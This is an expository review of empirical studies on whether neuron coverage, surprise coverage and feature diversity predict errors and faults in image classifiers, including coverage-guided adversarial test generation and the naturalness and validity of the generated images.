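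### What the positive results for surprise coverage mean

Surprise coverage did much better, and Ming Yan and colleagues recommend it for guiding the search for errors. The likelihood-based form correlated positively with errors in all 30 combinations. The distance-based form also correlated positively almost everywhere. The clear exception was CIFAR-100, where the correlation ranged from −0.60 to −0.26.

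It should do well in this experiment because inputs that the network classifies correctly tend to resemble the training data, so they share the buckets at the low end of the 1,000-bucket scale. Unusual inputs spread over the rest of the scale, and each additional one has a good chance of landing in an empty bucket.

But the study fixed only the size of the test sets and let the share of adversarial images vary. LeNet-5 has an accuracy of 98.72% on MNIST, so it mislabels only 128 of the 10,000 natural test images. A test set of 800 images with 70% errors must contain 560 misclassified images, most of them adversarial. The share of adversarial images therefore rises with the share of errors, and a criterion that merely detects adversarial images would get an excellent score.

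That would still be useful for detecting attacks, but it is weaker evidence that surprise coverage can find the mistakes a network makes on ordinary images.

The scores also depend on the upper limit for excluding irrelevant inputs. Ming Yan and colleagues had no guidance on how to set it, so after consulting the criterion's designers they used the highest surprise value among all the test inputs, which excluded nothing. They then lowered the limit on ResNet-20 to exclude the most surprising 2 to 10% of inputs, and the correlation with errors fell steadily as more were excluded. Some of the excluded inputs were probably meaningless and others real errors, but the criterion cannot distinguish them.

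### Coverage as a measure of class variety

Ming Yan and colleagues also tested whether coverage rises with the number of classes in a test set. They kept each test set at 800 inputs and the share of errors at 50%, and raised the number of classes in ten steps, with 100 test sets at each step. NC rose with the number of classes on every image classifier, with correlations from 0.65 to 1.00. TKNC had similar correlations, from 0.72 to 1.00. NBC, SNAC and surprise coverage showed no consistent relationship with the number of classes.

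These coefficients somewhat overstate the correlation, because Ming Yan and colleagues computed each one from the median coverage at the ten steps, which removes the variation between individual test sets. The finding is still plausible, because it agrees with Pei and colleagues' observation that images of different digits have fewer active neurons in common than images of the same digit. If different classes activate partly different neurons, a test set with more classes will activate more neurons in total.

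Class variety also explains why NC improves so much in the "tenth" columns of the table. When LeNet-5 mistakes a 3 for an 8, the image probably activates some neurons that usually respond to 8s. In a test set that contains only 3s, these neurons would otherwise be uncovered, so coverage rises with the number of errors. If the test set contains every digit, real 8s already activate these neurons, and the mistake doesn't raise coverage. On MNIST the correlation weakened steadily as the number of classes grew, as this explanation predicts.

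Ming Yan and colleagues interpret this as favorable to neuron-based criteria, and they suggest generating tests from one class at a time. In a trial on MNIST, a search guided by NC produced more failures when its 200 starting images came from fewer classes. But they don't describe a matching search without NC, so the trial doesn't show how much the guidance contributed.

The finding is less useful for judging an existing test set. If every image in the set is a 3, the tester can find the mistakes without measuring neurons, by looking for any prediction other than 3. If the set contains only ten of the CIFAR-100 classes, this check misses cases where the network confuses two of those ten, but any prediction outside the ten is still certain to be wrong.

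### Counting faults instead of misclassifications

All the results so far come from counting every misclassified input as a separate success for the tester. Ming Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether different errors came from the same bug, because sorting them by hand would take enormous effort. They add that the number of errors matters in its own right, since failing inputs can help developers improve the network.

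Counting errors and counting faults can rank test sets in opposite orders. Suppose one set of 100 digits contains 30 misclassifications, all of them sevens with a bar through the stem, and another contains 12, with eight different causes. The first set has more errors, but the second reveals eight faults rather than one. The developers might repair the first set's single fault by adding barred sevens to the training data.

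Once an image has activated a neuron, further images that activate it do not change NC. Thirty barred sevens will probably add little more coverage than three, so NC is unlikely to track a failure count that consists largely of repeats. Pei and colleagues included coverage in DeepXplore to find different root causes, even though this meant finding fewer failures. A defender of coverage could therefore argue that most studies have measured the wrong outcome.

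In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2021), Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues tested coverage against an estimate of the number of faults. They clustered misclassified images by their visual features and by how the network got them wrong. They counted each cluster as one fault, on the assumption that similar images fail for similar reasons. A test set's score was the number of clusters its failures fell into, so thirty failures from one cluster counted once.

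They applied this to five networks and four datasets, concentrating on natural images because adversarial ones are mostly unrealistic. They found no correlation between coverage and faults in these test sets. This is the more damaging result for the original idea, because coverage was supposed to be good at finding different faults, which makes this outcome a much more suitable test of it than a raw count of errors.

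Aghababaeyan and colleagues had more success with a measure that ignores the tested network altogether. They ran each image through VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, and recorded the activations of one of its deeper layers as a list of features. If V is the matrix with one row of features per image in the test set S, the geometric diversity of the set is

$$G(S)=\det(VV^{\top})$$

This is the squared volume of the shape the rows span. For two images whose feature lists have length 1, it equals the squared sine of the angle between the lists. The score is 1 if the lists are at right angles, 0.03 if they are 10 degrees apart, and 0 if the images are identical. A test set therefore gets a high score only if its images differ in what they show.

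Geometric diversity correlated positively with the number of faults, did far better than the coverage criteria, and was quicker to compute. It also needs no access to the tested network, which helps when another company owns the network.

The comparison somewhat favours geometric diversity, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues used image features both to measure diversity and to define the faults. They treated each group of images with similar features as a fault, and a test set that is widely spread over features is likely to include images from more of these groups. The clustering can also split one real cause into several groups or merge several causes into one. These doubts apply more to the success of diversity than to the failure of coverage. Still, if the groups matched the real faults poorly, a weak link between coverage and faults could have gone unnoticed.

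### Whether the two studies conflict

Ming Yan and colleagues present their conclusions as fairly positive, while Aghababaeyan and colleagues find coverage inadequate for guiding tests, but they mostly agree on the neuron-based criteria. In test sets that contained every class, Ming Yan and colleagues found that NC, TKNC and KMNC did not usually rise with errors, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that coverage did not rise with faults. The positive results for NC came from test sets restricted to a tenth of the classes.

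Ming Yan and colleagues measured diversity by counting classes and found that NC follows it closely, whereas Aghababaeyan and colleagues measured differences in visual features and found that coverage doesn't follow diversity at all. Both findings could be true, because a test set with ten nearly identical examples of each digit would have all ten classes but rather low geometric diversity. NC could respond to the classes but not to how varied the images are within each class.

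The strong results for surprise coverage are harder to reconcile with Aghababaeyan and colleagues' general conclusion about coverage criteria. The groups used different inputs and measured different outcomes, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The errors that Ming Yan and colleagues studied came largely from adversarial examples, which tend to have unusual activations. Natural mistakes may have ordinary activations, as when a badly written 4 produces much the same activations as a 9. A test set could also contain many surprising errors with the same cause, which would raise the count of misclassifications but not the count of faults.

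Testers who want many failing inputs and expect attacks have some reason to try surprise coverage. To learn how many different weaknesses a network has on ordinary images, there is better evidence for choosing images that look different from one another, and little reason to measure neuron coverage.

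## Fault detection when tests are generated to raise coverage

Most of the experiments so far measured the coverage of test sets that researchers had built for other reasons. DeepXplore uses coverage as a target, altering images so that more neurons activate. Harel-Canada and colleagues studied this use on a much larger scale, generating 2,095 test sets with attacks also designed to raise neuron coverage (NC). They checked whether the sets with higher NC contained more failures.

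### Building the test sets

Each test set began as 100 randomly selected images, with the same number from every class. The researchers then altered all 100 with PGD or CW and measured NC and the attack success rate on the altered set. All the sets were the same size, which avoids the problem with DeepGauge's comparison.

Four of the eight networks classify MNIST digits and have between 478 and 35,410 neurons. ResNet56 and DenseNet121 classify CIFAR-10 images and have more than 500,000 neurons each. DAVE2 and a variant, DAVE2-N, take a photograph of a road and return a steering angle.

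Harel-Canada and colleagues varied the strength of the attacks. They let PGD change each pixel value by at most 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran CW at three confidence settings, and a higher setting makes it search for a more confident wrong answer. They measured NC at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75.

Steering angles have no right or wrong label, so the researchers counted failures on the driving networks by dividing the range from −25 to +25 degrees into 25 bands of 2 degrees and treating each band as a class. A tiny change in angle can therefore count as a failure if it crosses into the next band, while a change of 1.9 degrees may not count if it stays within the same band.

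### The term that raises coverage

Ma and colleagues had found that ordinary attacks barely change NC. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards evenly spread activations. With this term, CW looks for the change δ to an image x that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \alpha L(h(x+\delta),y)+\|\delta\|_\infty+\lambda\sum_{l}\operatorname{div}(\operatorname{out}_l(x+\delta),U)\quad\text{subject to }x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

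The first two parts make up the ordinary attack. L is CW's loss, which falls as the network h moves away from the correct label y, and α sets the weight of that loss. The second part is the largest change to any pixel value. The condition at the end keeps all n pixel values between 0 and 1.

The third part is new. In it, out_l is the list of activations of layer l for the altered image, U is a uniform distribution, in which every neuron has an equal share, and div measures how far apart the two are. The weight λ sets how strongly the loss penalises that difference. Harel-Canada and colleagues used λ = 0, which is the ordinary attack, and powers of ten from 1 to 100,000. PGD maximises its loss, so the penalty has to be subtracted there.

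For div they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If p_i is neuron i's share of the total activation in a layer of m neurons, the divergence from the uniform distribution is

$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i\log(m\,p_i)$$

D is 0 if all the neurons are equally active, and reaches its maximum, log m, if one neuron has all the activation. Reducing D pulls every neuron's activation towards the layer's average, which is meant to lift silent neurons over the threshold.

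The term does not include NC itself. Harel-Canada's 2019 master's thesis, an earlier version of the study with six of the eight networks and 1,623 test sets, explains why. Computing NC took between 1 and 94 seconds depending on the network, and the attacks run for thousands of steps. At 94 seconds a step, 1,000 steps would take 26 hours. NC is also poorly suited to an attack that follows gradients, because it stays constant until a neuron crosses the threshold and then jumps.

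Evenness is an imperfect substitute for NC, though. In a layer with activations of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, the average is 0.4. Moving each activation halfway to the average gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and D falls from 0.49 to 0.10. But the study follows Pei and colleagues in rescaling each layer to run from 0 to 1 before applying the threshold, and after rescaling both lists are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. NC is therefore the same at every threshold, even though the activations are far more even. To raise NC, the attack has to change the relative spacing of the activations.

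### How much coverage rose

Coverage did rise in most cases. These are the figures at a threshold of 0.2, with the last column calculated from the average percentage increases that Harel-Canada and colleagues report:

| Network | Task | Neurons | NC of the original images | Average NC of the altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | digits | 478 | 61.2% | 75.0% |
| FCNet10 | digits | 3,206 | 16.8% | 26.0% |
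| Conv1DNet | digits | 35,410 | 12.7% | 13.8% |
| Conv2DNet | digits | 15,230 | 23.9% | 26.1% |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 532,490 | 26.9% | 28.0% |
| DenseNet121 | CIFAR-10 | 563,210 | 12.9% | 13.8% |
| DAVE2 | steering | 82,669 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| DAVE2-N | steering | 82,669 | 14.7% | 18.6% |

The increases are large on the two small digit networks but only about 1 percentage point on the two CIFAR-10 classifiers. One likely reason is that the researchers applied the term to one layer at a time, while NC counts neurons in the whole network. In the CIFAR-10 classifiers, they tried only six of the 56 or 121 layers. According to the thesis, applying the term to all layers at once also raised coverage, and with smaller weights.

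Average neuron coverage fell on the driving networks at higher thresholds. On DAVE2, it fell by 5.8% of its original value at a threshold of 0.5 and by 16.2% at 0.75. On DAVE2-N, it fell by 1.3% at 0.75.

The comparison is with unaltered images, so it reflects the combined effect of the term and the attack. Ma and colleagues saw almost no change in NC from attacks alone, so the term probably caused most of the difference.

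### Correlations between coverage and attack success

Two attacks, eight networks and four thresholds give 64 correlations between NC and the attack success rate. According to the thesis, these are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line rather than whether two orderings agree. They again range from −1 to +1, and Harel-Canada and colleagues call a correlation weak up to 0.3 in size, moderate up to 0.7 and strong above that.

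| Attack and threshold | FCNet5 | FCNet10 | Conv1DNet | Conv2DNet | ResNet56 | DenseNet121 | DAVE2 | DAVE2-N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, t = 0 | −0.20 | −0.67 | – | −0.16 | −0.46 | −0.83 | 0.02 | – | −0.38 |
| CW, t = 0.2 | −0.23 | 0.76 | – | −0.20 | 0.59 | −0.21 | −0.17 | – | 0.09 |
| CW, t = 0.5 | −0.18 | 0.75 | – | −0.29 | 0.58 | −0.06 | −0.27 | – | 0.09 |
| CW, t = 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.04 | – | −0.23 | 0.57 | 0.13 | −0.21 | – | 0.06 |
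| PGD, t = 0 | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.58 | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| PGD, t = 0.2 | −0.52 | −0.16 | −0.37 | −0.04 | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.16 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| PGD, t = 0.5 | −0.52 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.16 | 0.53 | 0.20 | −0.45 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| PGD, t = 0.75 | −0.32 | 0.14 | 0.05 | −0.36 | 0.21 | 0.11 | −0.34 | −0.08 | −0.07 |

Only 2 of the 64 correlations between coverage and attack success rate are strong and positive, and 33 are negative. Another eight have no value, because a correlation is undefined when one of the two quantities never varies. The study reports correlations between coverage and class balance for the same test sets, so coverage did vary, and the constant quantity must have been the attack success rate.

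Both strong positive results come from FCNet10 under CW, but the correlation for this network varies widely with the threshold. It is −0.67 at a threshold of 0, 0.76 at 0.2, and 0.04 at 0.75. The images and failures are the same in all three cases, so the choice of threshold can determine whether higher coverage appears to go with fewer failures or more.

Coverage can rise at one threshold and fall at another. Suppose an attack changes a layer's activations for an image from 0, 0, 0.3 and 1.0 to 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0. The number of neurons above 0 rises from two to three. But after rescaling, the third neuron drops from 0.3 to 0.15 because the largest activation has doubled, so the number above 0.2 falls from two to one.

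The correlation also varies, even in sign, with the attack and the network. For FCNet10 at a threshold of 0.2, it is 0.76 with CW and −0.16 with PGD. For FCNet5, the same kind of network with fewer layers, it is −0.23 with CW at that threshold. When all six classifiers in the thesis are pooled, the correlation at a threshold of 0 is −0.31 with CW and 0.34 with PGD.

ResNet56 provides the strongest evidence for coverage. Its correlations between coverage and attack success are 0.52 to 0.59 at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 with both attacks. Harel-Canada and colleagues count these against coverage only because they required a strong correlation, which is a high bar. A correlation of 0.59 means that coverage accounts for about a third of the variation in attack success, which would be useful if testers could rely on it. But DenseNet121, which does the same task about as accurately, has correlations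 between −0.21 and 0.20 in the same four settings, and nobody could have known in advance which network would have the higher correlations.

### Whether higher coverage means fewer failures

The abstract of the Harel-Canada paper claims that "higher neuron coverage leads to fewer defects detected". The correlations do not support this very well. The 33 negative results include every correlation below zero, however small, and 23 of them are weak. Each combination of network and attack has about 130 test sets on average, so a correlation of 0.1 in either direction could easily arise by chance.

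Of the correlations with an absolute value of at least 0.3, ten are negative and nine are positive. Seven of the eight averages in the last column lie between −0.08 and 0.10. If higher coverage generally reduced the number of failures, clearly more of the sizeable correlations should be negative than positive.

The exception is the average of −0.38 for CW at a threshold of 0. Harel-Canada and colleagues consider this threshold undesirable for comparisons because most of the networks are already highly activated at it. DenseNet121 has the most negative correlation in the table, −0.83, but the original images already activated 96.46% of its neurons at that threshold, and the altered images raised this figure by an average of only 0.04% of its value. The correlation may well be real, but the difference in coverage is too small to matter to a tester.

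The body of the paper is more cautious than the abstract. Harel-Canada and colleagues write there that they found a lack of correlation, which doesn't establish anything about causes, and that they don't claim NC is useless. They warn against making it the objective of test generation, partly because they also found that raising it tended to make images less natural and predictions less balanced. It is fair to say that the results show no dependable relation between NC and fault detection, but saying that raising NC harms fault detection would overstate them.

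### Competition between coverage and the attack

A more basic problem with reading these correlations as evidence about coverage is that the added term competes with the attack's original objective. An ordinary attack is optimized only to make the network fail, while the extended attack must also make activations even.

This is clearest with PGD, because it raises or lowers each pixel according to the sign of the combined gradient. Suppose that raising a certain pixel increases the classification loss at a rate of 0.5 and the unevenness penalty at a rate of 0.01. The combined rate is 0.5 − 0.01λ. At λ = 10 this is 0.4, so PGD raises the pixel, which moves the network closer to a mistake. At λ = 100 it is −0.5, so PGD lowers the pixel, which reduces the classification loss that the attack was meant to increase.

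Average success fell at every increase in the weight, as Harel-Canada and colleagues report:

| Weight λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

This would probably happen with almost any demanding extra goal. If the attack were also rewarded for tinting images blue, a high weight on that reward would make the images bluer and the attack less successful. Blueness would then correlate negatively with the classifier's failures because the attack was pursuing two goals at once, whether or not blue images are good at exposing faults.

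*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a later study of the same measures, describes the additional term as harming PGD. Harel-Canada and colleagues respond that it doesn't have to, since about 23% of their test sets had an attack success rate of 100%. If they used the seven weights equally often, only 14% of the sets lacked the term, so some sets with the term must have reached 100%. The two goals are therefore sometimes compatible, but the averages still fall by almost half.

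If the weight raises coverage and lowers success, it should push the correlations below zero even if coverage has no bearing on failures. But most of the averages are close to zero. Coverage may have responded too irregularly to the weight for this effect to show, or coverage may have some positive relationship with failures that this effect cancelled out.

Attack strength could bias the correlations in the other direction. A PGD attack that may change pixels by 0.3 can more easily fool the network and activate new neurons than one limited to 0.1. The correlations combine test sets with all three limits, so this difference alone could make coverage and attack success rise together.

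A cleaner analysis would compare only test sets with the same weight, attack strength and target layer. It would also add a control term that is equally hard to satisfy but unrelated to neurons, to see whether attack success falls by the same amount. Harel-Canada and colleagues published their code and materials for generating the test sets, so other researchers could try both.

A tester who adds this term to PGD or CW should still expect fewer failures, on average, from the same number of images. DeepXplore reports a similar trade-off in search time, as well as the drop in the number of disagreements. Raising the weight on coverage from 0.5 to 3 increased the time to find the first disagreement on all five datasets, for instance from 0.19 to 0.26 seconds on MNIST and from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds on the PDF malware data.

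The attack success rate counts misclassifications, so the experiment can't show whether the remaining failures had more varied causes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues consider such counts a highly misleading basis for comparison.

### Test sets from DeepXplore and DeepTest

Harel-Canada and colleagues anticipated that another way of raising coverage might give better results, so they repeated the analysis on the MNIST and driving datasets using the public versions of two existing tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest. DeepTest, from 2018, uses NC to guide its choice of transformations for road images and checks whether the steering angle still makes sense. Its developers had reported preliminary evidence that NC correlates with finding defects.

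Neither DeepXplore nor DeepTest produced a strong positive correlation between NC and fault detection, so the new penalty term cannot be the only cause of the poor results. The check is partial, because DeepXplore also maximises a weighted sum of disagreement and neuron activation, and these two goals compete in much the same way. DeepTest is the better comparison, since it transforms whole images instead of adding a penalty to a gradient attack.

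Harel-Canada and colleagues also give less detail here than for their own method. They report that no correlation was strong enough to support the hypothesis, so some may have been moderate, like those of ResNet56. Both tools turned many road scenes into completely white images, still labelled with the original steering angles. Nobody could steer correctly from a white image, so a failure on one reveals little about the network.

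Experiments without a coverage term avoid the problem of competing goals. In one such study, by Ming Yan and colleagues, NC was still a poor guide to errors in test sets that contained every class. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) compares ordinary CIFAR-10 test images with adversarial examples from the CW and PGD attacks, which succeeded more than 98% of the time on all three networks tested. A criterion that reflects the ability to reveal faults should score the adversarial examples higher, but NC, TKNC and TKNP all scored the ordinary images higher.

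That comparison is also limited, because it compares collections made up almost entirely of failures with ordinary images, a choice testers rarely face. Still, its attacks pursued only one goal, so competition between goals cannot explain why NC ranked the sets in the wrong order. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the empirical evidence on coverage criteria generally discouraging.

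## Whether high-coverage images stay natural and balanced across classes

The attack success rate counts every altered image that the network gets wrong, even if the image no longer looks natural. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore also measured whether their altered images still resembled real photographs and whether the network's predictions were spread over all the classes.

### Why a test image has to make sense

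Testers usually want to know how often a classifier will fail in use. If p(x) is the probability of meeting image x in use, and fail(x) is 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is

$$\text{failure rate in use}=\sum_x p(x)\,\text{fail}(x)$$

An image that could never occur has p(x) = 0, so a failure on it adds nothing to this sum. Some of these images, like the completely white road scenes that DeepXplore and DeepTest produced, have no right answer.

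Ordinary programs often check their inputs, as when a square-root function rejects a negative number, but image classifiers usually don't. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of an animal classifier that is given a picture of a car and still returns the name of an animal.

A neural network has no separate check that rejects invalid inputs, and this affects its coverage score. In an ordinary program, an invalid input runs only the code that checks and rejects it, so it can't raise the coverage of the code that processes valid inputs. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) point out in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* that a network lacks this separation. Valid and invalid images activate many of the same neurons, and a coverage score counts both equally.

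Strange images are still relevant if someone may attack the system, because an attacker can submit any image. An unrealistic image can also be a fair test. Most people would recognise a crudely edited photograph of a dog as a dog, and a good classifier should too. Riccio and Tonella therefore call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, whether or not it looks realistic.

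### Inception Score and FID

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured naturalness with two automatic metrics from research on image generators. Both use Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, instead of a human judge.

The Inception Score (IS) is high if Inception recognises each image with confidence and the set as a whole contains many different things. Let p(y|x) be the probabilities that Inception gives to its 1,000 classes for image x, and p(y) their average over all N images. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence D as the measure of difference,

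$$IS=\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_x D\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right)$$

A set of ten images scores 10 if Inception assigns each one to a different class with certainty, and 1, the lowest possible score, if it assigns them all to the same class.

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and found that it followed the amount of noise in images more consistently than IS. FID compares two sets of images through the activations of a late Inception layer, usually 2,048 numbers per image. If m and C are the mean and covariance of these numbers in one set, and m_w and C_w those in the other, then

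$$FID=\|m-m_w\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With only one number per image, this is the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A lower FID means that the altered images are closer to the originals, and so more natural.

Neither measure suits handwritten digits, so Harel-Canada and colleagues applied them only to the two CIFAR-10 classifiers and the two driving networks.

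### Naturalness as coverage rises

There are 64 correlations between neuron coverage (NC) and image naturalness, one for each combination of four networks, two attacks, four coverage thresholds and two naturalness measures. In 44 of them, higher coverage went with less natural images. Only one showed a strong link between higher coverage and more natural images, a correlation of 0.73 with Inception Score (IS) for DenseNet121 under the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack at a threshold of 0.2.

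As with attack success, that count includes correlations close to zero. But of the correlations of at least 0.3 in size, 33 link higher coverage to less natural images and only 7 to more natural ones. For attack success the split was 10 to 9, so the claim about naturalness is much better supported than the claim about failures.

These are the correlations between NC and FID, where a positive number means that images became less natural as coverage rose:

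| Network and attack | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, CW | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| ResNet56, PGD | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.46 | −0.14 |
| DenseNet121, CW | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| DenseNet121, PGD | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| DAVE2, CW | 0.61 | −0.22 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| DAVE2, PGD | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| DAVE2-N, CW | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
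| DAVE2-N, PGD | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

FID usually rose with NC, but the two had little relationship on DenseNet121. Eight of these 32 correlations are negative, which contradicts Harel-Canada and colleagues' claim that increasing NC "invariably increases FID". They correctly say that none is strongly negative, as the lowest is −0.31.

IS sometimes contradicts FID. On DenseNet121 under CW, its correlations with coverage run from 0.46 to 0.73, which would mean images became more natural. On DAVE2-N under CW at a threshold of 0, IS improved with coverage (correlation 0.56) while FID got worse (0.88) on the same images. IS is probably less trustworthy than FID for driving, because road photographs show similar scenes and IS is higher for more varied images.

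Harel-Canada and colleagues show two example test sets. One has an NC of 0.29, an IS of 1.97 and an FID of 0.10. The other has an NC of 0.33, an IS of 1.48 and an FID of 2.96. Both sets look distorted, the second clearly more so, though their coverage differs by only 4 percentage points. The paper doesn't give the attack settings for either set, so a stronger attack on the second may explain much of the extra distortion.

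Some loss of naturalness is built into their version of CW. The only thing that keeps the attack's changes small is a penalty equal to the largest change to any pixel value, which can be at most 1. At the highest weight on even activations, 100,000, reducing the unevenness by 0.00001 offsets the largest possible penalty. The attack can therefore distort the image heavily for a tiny gain in evenness.

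PGD has a fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. More than half of its correlations with naturalness were not statistically significant, which Harel-Canada and colleagues attribute to that limit. Yet PGD produced the two highest values in the table, 0.97 and 0.96. The mix of three attack strengths may have inflated both, since stronger attacks distort images more.

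DeepXplore and DeepTest produced far less natural images, as measured by FID. Harel-Canada and colleagues report that their own average FID differed from that of these tools by factors of 458 and 3,887. They call their own scores "higher", which must be a slip for "lower", because they present the comparison as evidence that their images are more natural.

### Whether FID works on 100 images

Each of these test sets has only 100 images. *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020) quotes FID's developers as advising more than 2,048. FID represents each image with 2,048 numbers, so the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 100 images. Experiments in *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024) suggest that a reliable FID needs more than 20,000 images.

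Small samples tend to make FID too high. Suppose two sets of N images come from the same source, so the true distance is 0, and each of the 2,048 numbers has a variance of 1. Chance differences between the two means alone then add 2 × 2,048/N to the FID on average, which is 41 for sets of 100 images and 0.2 for sets of 20,000.

In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), cutting each set of medical images from 600 to 50 raised a version of FID by a median of 29%, although the generator and the pool of images stayed the same. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), an unbiased alternative, hardly changed on the same images.

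Giving every test set the same size does not fully solve the problem. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) found that the bias differs between image generators, so one generator can look better at one sample size and worse at another. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that FID has no unbiased estimator, so no formula can remove the bias in general. Researchers were still working on better estimates in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026).

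These warnings apply to independent samples of images, and the sets in the coverage study may not be independent. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe FID as the distance from the original images. If they compared each altered set with its own 100 originals, an unaltered set would score exactly 0 and much of the sampling error would cancel out. They probably did make this comparison, because visibly distorted images scored only 0.10.

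The low scores could also come from a different Inception layer. For sets of fewer than 2,048 images, *pytorch-fid 0.3.0*, a version of the software cited in the study, offers a layer with only 64 numbers per image. According to its documentation, using this layer changes the scale of the scores, and they may no longer match visual quality. The study describes the usual layer and doesn't mention using a different one.

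FID therefore gives a rough measure here of how far an attack moved a set of images, but it doesn't reliably measure naturalness, because a realistic change in the weather would also move a road photograph away from the original.

### How many generated tests are invalid

Dola and colleagues tested this more directly by classifying each generated image as valid or invalid. They tested three tools guided by NC, namely DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. DLFuzz changes an image to make one network misclassify it, while DeepConcolic combines ordinary runs of the network with a symbolic analysis of its computations. The eight classifiers recognised MNIST digits or house numbers from SVHN, a collection of colour photographs.

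Dola and colleagues' validator is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to reconstruct it. It is trained on the same images as the classifier, so it reconstructs images like these better than other images. They set the cut-off for rejecting images so that it best separated real digits from images of other things, such as clothing. On MNIST, the validator wrongly rejected only 0.3% of real digits.

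On average, the validator rejected 42% of the generated tests. It rejected every DeepConcolic image. For DeepXplore, the share rejected depended on the type of change. On the MNIST classifiers, the validator rejected more than 90% of the tests made by covering part of the image, but less than 1% of those made by adding small patches.

Dola and colleagues then measured the coverage of the valid and invalid tests separately, using NC, KMNC, NBC and SNAC. In one example, 100 valid DeepXplore images covered 69.2% of the neurons in LeNet-1, and 100 invalid ones covered 67.3%. Together they covered 80.8%, so the total includes six of the network's 52 neurons that only invalid images covered.

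Across all networks, tools and criteria, the invalid tests matched or exceeded the coverage of the valid ones in 72% of comparisons. This figure overstates the advantage of invalid tests, since a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which produced no valid tests. For the other two tools, the paper's tables show higher coverage for invalid tests in 29 comparisons, for valid tests in 26, and a tie in 9.

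The number of tests in each group probably affects coverage too. DLFuzz produced almost no invalid tests for one MNIST classifier, and these reached a KMNC of 1.6%, compared with 47.5% for the valid ones. The rise from 69.2 to 80.8% came with twice as many images, and another 100 valid images might also have activated new neurons. It is safer to conclude that these criteria can't distinguish valid from invalid tests. On three of the four SVHN classifiers, both kinds of DeepXplore test had the same NC.

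Dola and colleagues added the validator's score to DeepXplore's objective to steer the search toward familiar-looking images as well. From 200 starting images for LeNet-1, this raised the number of valid tests from 1 to 29. Coverage was at least as high as that of the valid tests from ordinary DeepXplore on all eight networks, so high coverage doesn't require unnatural images.

However, the number of tests judged invalid depends heavily on the validator. When Dola and colleagues repeated the check with another generative model, PixelCNN++, it rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST images, whereas the autoencoder had rejected less than 1% of them for one of the four classifiers.

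### What people recognise

Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people to judge images from five test generators. They ran the generators on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet classifiers, starting from images of the digit 5 or of pizza, and kept only the misclassified images. Two people labeled each image or marked it as invalid, and the researchers discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity.

The table shows the three generators that can optimize for coverage. DeepXplore and DLFuzz target NC, and Sinvad, which alters the latent code of a generative model, can target surprise coverage. The automated validator is the autoencoder method of Dola and colleagues.

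| Dataset | Tool | Automated validator accepts | People accept | Valid images that keep their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 58% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 77% | 79% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 95% |
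| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100% | 60% | 83% |

People accepted far more of the MNIST images than the validator did. Real MNIST digits have a black background, so the validator treats faint background noise as a sign that an image is invalid, while people can still read the digit. On DeepXplore's MNIST images, the validator rejected 65 of the 75 that people accepted and accepted all 18 that people rejected. The 42% from Dola and colleagues is therefore a poor estimate of how many generated images are unrecognisable to people.

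The last column shows a different problem: altering an image can change its correct label. If a 5 has become a convincing 1, a classifier that returns 1 is right, but these tools count any prediction other than the original label as a failure. Only 9% of Sinvad's valid SVHN images kept their original label, so nearly all of its apparent failures on SVHN were false alarms, as were half of DLFuzz's.

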